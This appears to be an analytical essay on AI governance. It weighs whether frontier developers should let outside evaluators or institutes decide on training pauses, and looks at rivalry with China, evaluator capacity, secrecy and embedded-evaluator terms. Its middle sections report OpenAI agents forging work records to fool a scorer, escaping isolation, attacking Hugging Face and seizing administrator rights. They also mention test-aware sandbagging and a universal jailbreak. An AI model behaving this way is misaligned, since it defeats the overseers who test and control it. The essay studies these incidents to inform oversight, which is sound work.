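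Scores from different companies are hard to compare. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 117. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens, its error per token is 0.9. If the other divides it into 180, its error per token is 0.65, so it seems to have crossed a limit that the first is still far from. Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove this difference. But rivals still couldn't repeat OpenAI's tests, which use its own private code. An outside body could solve both problems by testing every company's model on the same secret text.

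If Alder is three months ahead of Birch, it reaches a common limit first and has to wait while Birch catches up. Under a shared trigger, both stop on the same day and Alder keeps its lead. The leading company would therefore probably prefer the trigger, and the companies behind it would prefer the limit. In either case, Birch could not overtake Alder as long as Birch obeyed.

### What six weeks costs

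Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead, and a second would use up almost all of it. If it were only one month ahead, the first delay would put it behind.

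The six-week figure assumes that the rival continues at full speed while the paused company achieves nothing. But Anthropic's researchers are still working on smaller projects, and OpenAI lost time to its own pauses in the summer and autumn. Anthropic has therefore probably lost less than six weeks to OpenAI, though nobody outside the companies can say how much less.

Delay also costs a developer money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Every week of delay uses up some of that time, but the loss comes mostly from competition. If Birch's next model is late by the same six weeks, Alder's current model stays near the front for six weeks longer, and Alder can keep charging a good price for it. A shared trigger would therefore cost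 Alder much less money than a veto that applied to Alder alone.

### China

A shared trigger that covered only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes a slowdown mainly for this reason and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic says in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies have a large lead in computing power but that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

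In the game, a foreign rival lowers each company's payoff from a joint pause by some amount x. Alder and Birch then get 3 − x each if they both pause and still get 2 each if they both continue, so pausing is better only if x is less than 1. If x were 1.5, a body that forced both companies to pause would leave each with 1.5 instead of 2, and they would be right to resist it.

#### How far behind are Chinese developers?

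*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, compiles several estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that they have been about seven months behind on average. Epoch counts from public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before that, so the true gap may be larger. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this. The AI Futures Project gives a range of four to eight months.

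These figures come from a race in which Chinese developers can learn from American models. One way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. Chinese developers also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training materials that become cheaper after a few months.

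If American developers stopped, their Chinese rivals would soon have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if the American industry halted completely. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on training would make the United States lose some of its lead, but probably not all of it. Delaying releases might hardly reduce the lead at all, because a Chinese developer can't distil a model it can't use.

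Suppose that Alder and Birch would each lose 3 points in the game if they lost their whole lead to China, and proportionally fewer if they lost part of it. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so x is 0.6. The joint pause is then worth 2.4, more than the 2 from continuing. It stops being worthwhile after a little over two months, when it has used up a third of the lead. If Chinese developers needed a year to catch up, the limit would be four months. The 3 points are a guess, and the limit would be shorter if a Chinese lead were much worse than that. Still, the calculation shows why the China argument is weak against a pause of a few weeks and strong against one of several years.

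#### Doubts about the estimates

An American pause would give Chinese developers less to copy, but that benefit may be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90–99%. If the defences hold, Chinese developers should fall further behind, but a pause would do less to slow them because they would already have lost most of what they were copying. However, Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk says that in programming, much of what a model does remains visible to the customer, so Chinese developers can still learn from it.

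Theft could matter more to the American lead than speed. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If they race ahead with weak security, China could steal a very powerful model soon after they build it. A pause that gave them time to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is partly for this purpose.

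A few months' lead in models may also matter less than Trump suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China is content to stay a year or two behind in models for now and hopes to win by using AI faster in factories and weapons. If so, a six-week delay would be unlikely to decide the contest, though it might if AI were about to start improving itself very quickly.

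#### Including China

An agreement with China would largely remove x from the game, but compliance would be harder to check because a government can hide data centres that an embedded evaluator would never visit. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would need devices that monitor the traffic between chips and a way to find undeclared computers.

The Berkeley professors propose controlling the chips. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The professors think a global pause of this kind could last a decade or more, but they admit that countries would first have to count existing chips and that leaders in Washington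 and Beijing may lack the patience.

An agreement like that is far beyond what Alder and Birch could arrange. But they could accept a shared trigger that limited each pause to two months, or ended it early if Chinese developers were about to catch up.

### The companies that paused anyway

In the game, neither company should pause alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. The most likely explanation is that the game's scores are wrong for a short pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had good reason to fear that a second attack would drive away customers and bring in regulators. That fear can act like the penalty of 2 by making it less attractive to continue, whatever rivals do. Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence, because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

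These pauses show that a developer can survive losing a few weeks, but not that it could safely accept an outside order to stop. If a rival had suddenly pulled ahead, Anthropic could have begun its training run early. A company under an outside veto could not do that, and the order might come when a delay would hurt it most.

Alder could deal with much of this in the contract. It could let an institute delay each new model by up to six weeks, with the order lapsing if the institute found that a rival had released an equally dangerous model without good safeguards. Anthropic's own policy had a similar exception, but Anthropic decided when it applied, whereas the institute would decide under Alder's contract. The most time Alder could lose on any one model would be about the same as the delay Anthropic chose for itself, although repeated orders would add up. Fear of rivals is a good reason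 to refuse an unlimited veto, but it doesn't explain why no developer has accepted a limited one.

The concern about losing the lead to rivals is not a reason to oppose a body that binds every developer. Anthropic's policy says that, in the shorter term, independent bodies might review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary arrangements. Karnofsky has said he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

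Amodei has not been as clear about a pause that included China. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, and suspects he would not. Amodei also rejects a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes Anthropic can build it safely, and both reasons would still apply even if every rival stopped.

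## Are outside bodies technically able to decide?

Outside evaluators can find things that a developer has missed, but none has shown that it could judge every part of a pause decision within days. Developers haven't shown that they can do this reliably either. Weak capacity is therefore a good reason to limit an outside body's power at first, but not to withhold it entirely.

### Who makes this argument?

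In Felstead's paraphrase, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. The June essay he was discussing, the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, left open who should judge a pause but did not claim that nobody could.

Anthropic came closer to the claim in a legislative proposal the same month. Anthropic (2026) wrote that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but also that companies' self-assessments are not enough. It concluded that governments should help build up the evaluators, and that developers should have to engage an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment.

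In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei accepted that regulators often lack the information they need and that Congress can take years to act. He still wanted a power to block releases, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aircraft safety regulator. A month earlier, Anthropic (2026) asked whether governments or companies should be able to slow a runaway acceleration in AI research, but left the question open.

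OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't seem to have argued in public that outsiders are incapable of deciding when to pause. Their executives may well believe this, but that is an inference.

### What the judge would have to do

Suppose an institute has a veto over Alder's next release. Alder gives the institute the model on a Monday and wants an answer by the end of the following week.

The institute has to find out the most the model can do, a process evaluators call elicitation. It might let the model reason step by step before answering, or let it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If the model can break into a certain system in 20% of its attempts, a single test attempt will probably fail and make the model look harmless. With ten independent attempts, which a real attacker could easily make, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In 2024 Anthropic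 disclosed that some of its tests had lacked such basic techniques, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

The institute also has to work out what the results mean. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, or fail on purpose at something it can do. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their scorer more directly during the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They looked for ways to forge the records of their work because they expected an automated scorer to read them for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained forged entries, but all the forgeries it found were small experiments.

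Alder's safeguards need a separate test. If the institute's staff break the filters, the filters are too weak, but failing to break them in two weeks is only weak evidence that they are strong enough, because criminals will have longer.

Two weeks may be enough time to find grounds for starting a pause, but not for ending one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. So after a few days the institute could order Alder to wait, but it could then need much longer to tell whether Alder had fixed the cause. Alder's staff would need time for this too, but they could choose to restart without an answer.

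### Companies have trouble measuring too

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

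Anthropic's current threshold is partly about how much faster AI itself is improving. The company's productivity figures don't measure this, so an outsider with the same data would also have to make a judgment. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

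METR has similar trouble with its best-known measure, which estimates how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only "at least" 16 hours because it had too few longer tasks. If Alder's framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, neither Alder nor METR could have used this test to tell whether such a model had crossed it.

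Companies do learn things about a new model that test scores don't capture, because hundreds of their employees use it every day. An embedded evaluator could learn some of this by talking to those employees. But when the evidence is ambiguous, the interests of whoever judges it matter more, and a developer loses money if it decides that a threshold has been crossed.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

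The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best public evidence of what outsiders can do under pressure. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and published their report on 26 August, four weeks after they first arrived.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Someone deciding whether to let the work resume would need to know this,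 because closing one route to the internet wouldn't stop agents with impossible tasks from looking for another.

METR's questions also improved the evidence. OpenAI at first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR believes the agents in the combined set produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

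Three people could not read all this, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. They left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR caught these errors but expects it missed others, and it could not rule out that the model had lied. METR thinks human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but could not have finished such an investigation in the time available.

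The report doesn't show whether METR could have decided when OpenAI should restart. OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July and excluded its planned remedies. METR could explain much of what had gone wrong but had no chance to judge whether OpenAI had fixed it.

### The companies' own record

The agents continued after the period METR studied. Between 13 and 19 July, before OpenAI had traced the attack to them, they compromised some of the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator rights on one of its computer clusters. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An outsider watching the agents in May might have raised the alarm, though the researchers' accounts don't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the boards at the time.

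Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Also that year, OpenAI's tests failed to predict that its long-running model would keep trying to get around restrictions, and Anthropic found problems in more than a tenth of its training environments.

When Anthropic ran tests in the unsealed environments of an outside company, Irregular, neither company noticed the first break-in for about three months, which counts against both sides. Anthropic had to review 141,006 test runs to find three incidents. If each incident had occupied a single run, someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Even a very skilled reader with a small sample would probably have found nothing, so an outside judge needs the complete records and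 a good way to search them.

Outside bodies that run dangerous tests can also cause accidents, and the UK AI Security Institute had one with Mythos 5. Anthropic wants the law to require evaluators with access to run such tests to have security that matches the danger, which would add to their costs.

Counting failures would be an unfair way to compare the two records, because developers run far more tests than evaluators and so have more chances to go wrong. Developers also disclosed several of these failures themselves. But most of the failures happened to people with full access to the models and data. Access and expertise evidently don't prevent serious mistakes, so a developer can't reject an outside judge merely because that judge would sometimes be wrong.

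### Money and independence

The British institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. METR estimates that in the Hugging Face investigation alone it used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That amount equals 4% of the American unit's $10 million annual budget.

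METR accepts such credits but takes no payment from companies for its assessments. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics still doubt its independence because of a long list of financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which they think would make METR unacceptable to competitors. These ties have not prevented all cooperation, since OpenAI let METR investigate OpenAI's worst incident. But a company might accept advice from an organisation with ties to a rival and still refuse to let that organisation stop its training.

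Evaluators also have to worry about being invited back. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside evaluators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a veto would feel this pressure more strongly if the developer could replace it.

Anthropic proposes public or pooled funding for evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, and evaluators would gain less by staying friendly with any one company. It requires several good evaluators, however.

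### Can a developer rely on a government to judge?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

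The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so its staff were able to do such work. But it did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, twice within a month, Anthropic declined to submit a model.

The US soon reversed its request, The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported on 11 October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. Asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that the institute would be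 able to test the latest models.

If Alder had given the institute a veto under a contract that required its explicit approval, the American request would have blocked Alder's release for as long as the dispute lasted, for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. If the contract had instead treated silence as approval, it would have allowed Alder to release an untested model. Alder could name a substitute evaluator in advance, preferably one in Alder's own country.

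The American government has been unpredictable at home too. After it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, critics complained that it was regulating through emergency intervention instead of a clear process, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, called the approach "very ad hoc". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argued that the government should have the authority whatever its present abilities, just as a sport needs a referee who doesn't play for one of the teams.

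Gleave and Leahy are both right, and the law could reflect both points. Amodei would limit the power to block models to four kinds of risk and add protection against political favouritism. Anthropic offers legislators several possible safeguards. One would require the agency to ask a court to impose any penalty, with temporary orders for an imminent catastrophe. Another would let the agency act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. It could act, for example, if the evaluator lacked enough time or access, or if the developer's own assessment or the independent one had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This restriction would give the agency less room for favouritism and reduce the expertise it needed, but the outcome would depend heavily on the evaluator.

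### How good does the judge have to be?

A veto adds a second judgment to the company's own, because Alder can still hold back a model that the institute would allow. The institute can therefore be useful even if it is the worse judge. For example, if Alder misses 30% of dangerous models, the institute misses 40%, and their mistakes are independent, only 12% will get past both.

This protection also causes more needless delays. If Alder wrongly holds back 5% of safe models and the institute wrongly blocks 10%, about 14.5% of safe models will be delayed. The protection is also weaker if both make the same mistakes, which is likely when the institute relies on Alder's tests, or on Alder's model to analyse them.

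False alarms matter much more under a shared trigger, because a single one stops every developer. Suppose five developers each have a safe model, and the institute has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a second, independent institute had to confirm each failure, that chance would fall to about 5%. But if each institute recognises 60% of dangerous models, both will recognise only 36%. To have few false alarms, the industry would have to miss more dangerous models or pay for better evaluators.

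These invented numbers suggest that doubts about evaluators' competence are a much stronger objection to a shared trigger than to a veto over one company. A developer could reasonably accept today's evaluators as a second check on its own releases and still not want them to have the power to stop the whole industry.

### Weak capacity as cause and result

Outside bodies are weak partly because the field is young and governments set the budgets of their own institutes. Neither cause has to do with the companies' wish to decide for themselves. When Anthropic wrote the first framework in 2023, it could not have hired an experienced outside body to make pause decisions, because none existed.

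But evaluators can learn only from the work that companies let them do. METR's findings at OpenAI became more reliable as it received more transcripts and computing power, and its usage limit for OpenAI's models rose tenfold between the first visit and the last. A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates an American plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if necessary. METR, by contrast, praised OpenAI for sharing data and answering questions during a busy period.

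Evaluators have also had little practice making binding decisions. If no developer has to wait for a verdict, donors and governments have little reason to pay for a team that can reach one within days.

If outside evaluators' lack of competence were the main obstacle to giving them a veto, a developer could state what an evaluator must be able to do to receive one. No developer appears to have done so. A developer could also start with a question that outsiders can already answer, such as whether they can break a model's filters. Alder could promise not to release a model while an institute has a working way around its filters. The institute wouldn't need to measure everything the model can do, and Alder could check the finding by repeating the attack.

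## How do trade secrets and security limit what outsiders may see?

Alder could let an institute attack its filters without explaining how it trained the model. To answer harder questions, such as whether the model has learned to deceive its testers, the institute would need information that Alder hides from its rivals and from many of its own staff. Alder therefore has good reason to choose the institute carefully and bind it to secrecy. But the need for secrecy doesn't rule out an outside judge. Anthropic already lets six people from METR see roughly what its own risk assessors see.

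### What a developer has to protect

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have given secrecy as the reason no outsider has the final say over a pause.

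| What the developer protects | What a leak could do | Would a body deciding on a pause need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Help rivals catch up | Often, to see what behaviour the training rewards |
| Unreleased results | Reveal the developer's plans and progress | Yes |
| Model weights | Let a thief run the model without safeguards | It needs to use the model, but not to hold a copy |
| Customer data | Expose private or business information | Rarely |
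| Security flaws | Show attackers a way in | Yes, before the public learns of them |

Leaked weights would be the most dangerous loss, but outsiders can test a model while its weights stay on the developer's computers. For an evaluation in June, OpenAI gave METR remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers (METR, 2026).

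Training methods are harder to separate from risk. Suppose Alder rewards its model for writing code that passes automated checks. If the checks are easy to fool, the model may learn to cheat, and an evaluator could discover the weakness by reading the checks. But they may have cost millions of dollars to develop, and Birch would like to have them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, this kind of overlap between valuable secrets and evidence of risk has led to arguments and redactions.

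A body with a veto over releases would also need access to the exact version that customers will get. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Whatever the cause, a body with a veto would have had to block the release or take OpenAI's word for the fix.

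### Rivals and thieves

If Birch learns how Alder trains its models, Alder loses money, but the public may be just as safe. The harm could be far greater if criminals steal the weights of a dangerous model, and Alder can't take the weights back.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and stopping anyone from working inside two developers at once. Such rules would do little against a thief who hacks an honest evaluator's laptop. To prevent that kind of theft, a developer needs to limit how many people have access and secure the equipment they use.

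Every added reader is another person a thief could bribe, threaten or hack, but the risk grows by a smaller proportion when many people already have access. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the company's complete Risk Reports. If each reader independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18.1%. Adding six outside evaluators would raise it to about 18.6%. For a secret known to only ten people, adding six more would raise the chance from about 1.0% to 1.6%.

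The security objection is weak for documents that hundreds of employees can already read. It is stronger for the few things a developer guards most closely, such as copies of the weights, but an outside judge usually doesn't need those.

This calculation assumes that evaluators are as careful as employees. A small non-profit that holds several developers' secrets could be a tempting target, and it has less money than the developers to spend on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information restricted to small groups within METR. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises and computers, so fewer secrets leave the building.

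### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators usually have to sign confidentiality agreements. METR signed one for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often impose such terms on the firms they work with, but a developer with the right to approve the whole text could block an embarrassing finding.

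METR has had more freedom in other reviews. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed both the redactions and the argument. For a later review, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had cut from its public Risk Report of February 2026 and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) then published its judgment that the section on automated R&D did not adequately support its conclusion, which shows that an evaluator can keep a company's secrets and still criticise it in public.

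When a company redacts material from a report, an outside evaluator can tell readers whether the missing material matters. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

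OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. The two organisations also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers can't tell from the published text where the emphasis changed.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

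In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access" who would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He also wanted them to be able to publish their key findings without editorial control.

Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on the same day, 12 September. OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for this work included time to fix problems before findings are published. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company has ignored its own safety policy.

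Reuters' sources said that, in private negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October, but that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

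On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give six METR evaluators employee-like access. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

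Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture (the design of its network) remain off limits. METR can probably do most of its work without them. But if a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR would have good reason to ask about it.

METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information. These are the best publication terms that any developer is known to have given an embedded evaluator.

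Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier will investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

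The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, was the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this relationship conflicts with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Even with plenty of access, Accenture could be reluctant to publish something that would harm an important partner.

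Even with its access, METR can review only what its staff have time for. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them there.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

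On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements that give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a set task each. The terms vary considerably between agreements.

A team of six from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, safety tests and OpenAI's internal use of the models, and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

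*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually full terms for Transluce's six-week pilot, which starts in early December and examines OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

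Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which are the most relevant to a pause in training or internal use. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings, so the company's directors could act on a warning that the public would never see.

METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access as it studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for its findings, monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks to him like contract work.

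#### How far this falls short of an employee's access

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulties or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots.

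OpenAI must approve in advance the employees Apollo talks to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor stopped working for a week. Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story, though it could tell readers if OpenAI declined. These rules keep gossip out of the reports, but they also give an engineer who wants to raise a concern quietly good reason to stay silent.

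Recent dismissals may make employees even more cautious. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

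In response to the wider criticism, OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a pilot. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a central part of Amodei's proposal.

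### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal agency, stations examiners at the largest national banks. These examiners can read loan files, internal risk assessments and other records that a bank would never show a competitor. The bank doesn't choose its examiners or decide which records they may see.

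A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorisation must lose the job and can go to prison for up to a year. This law already covers staff at CAISI, the American government's testing unit, and Congress could impose a similar legal duty on a private institute. A developer's contract with METR can let the developer claim damages or end METR's access after a leak, but it can't make the leak a crime.

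Bank examiners publish much less than METR does, and their ratings of banks are secret, but their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. In an emergency, the order can take effect immediately, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. METR can warn Anthropic's managers and then the public, but the training continues if the managers disagree. Evaluators depend heavily on publication because they cannot give orders.

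An agency with the power to act may still act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but did not force it to fix them in time.

Anthropic could give METR a veto without showing it many more secrets. METR would need enough staff to reach a decision in time, and perhaps some information about the model's architecture, but it already has most of the access a judge would want. Secrecy better explains why OpenAI decides for itself, because its assessors see less, although OpenAI could choose to show them more.

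Under a shared trigger, one body would hold the secrets of every participating developer. Bank regulators manage this with competing banks, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The body could assign a separate team to each company and pass on only the order to stop. But Birch would still learn from the order that a rival's model had become dangerously capable, which is valuable information. With only a few developers participating, Birch could probably guess which rival it was.

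## How far is the aim to keep control of the company?

A developer that gave an outsider the final say over pauses would lose control of decisions that affect its revenue, its funding and its position against rivals. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that some analysts think no leading developer would slow down if doing so put these at risk. No company has said it keeps the decision to protect these interests, so this motive is an inference. It is a plausible reason to refuse a long or open-ended veto, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted short pauses that delayed their work and cost them money. A wish to keep making the decision themselves explains their conduct better than greed does. Corporate law makes it awkward to delegate the decision but probably doesn't forbid it.

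### The money at stake

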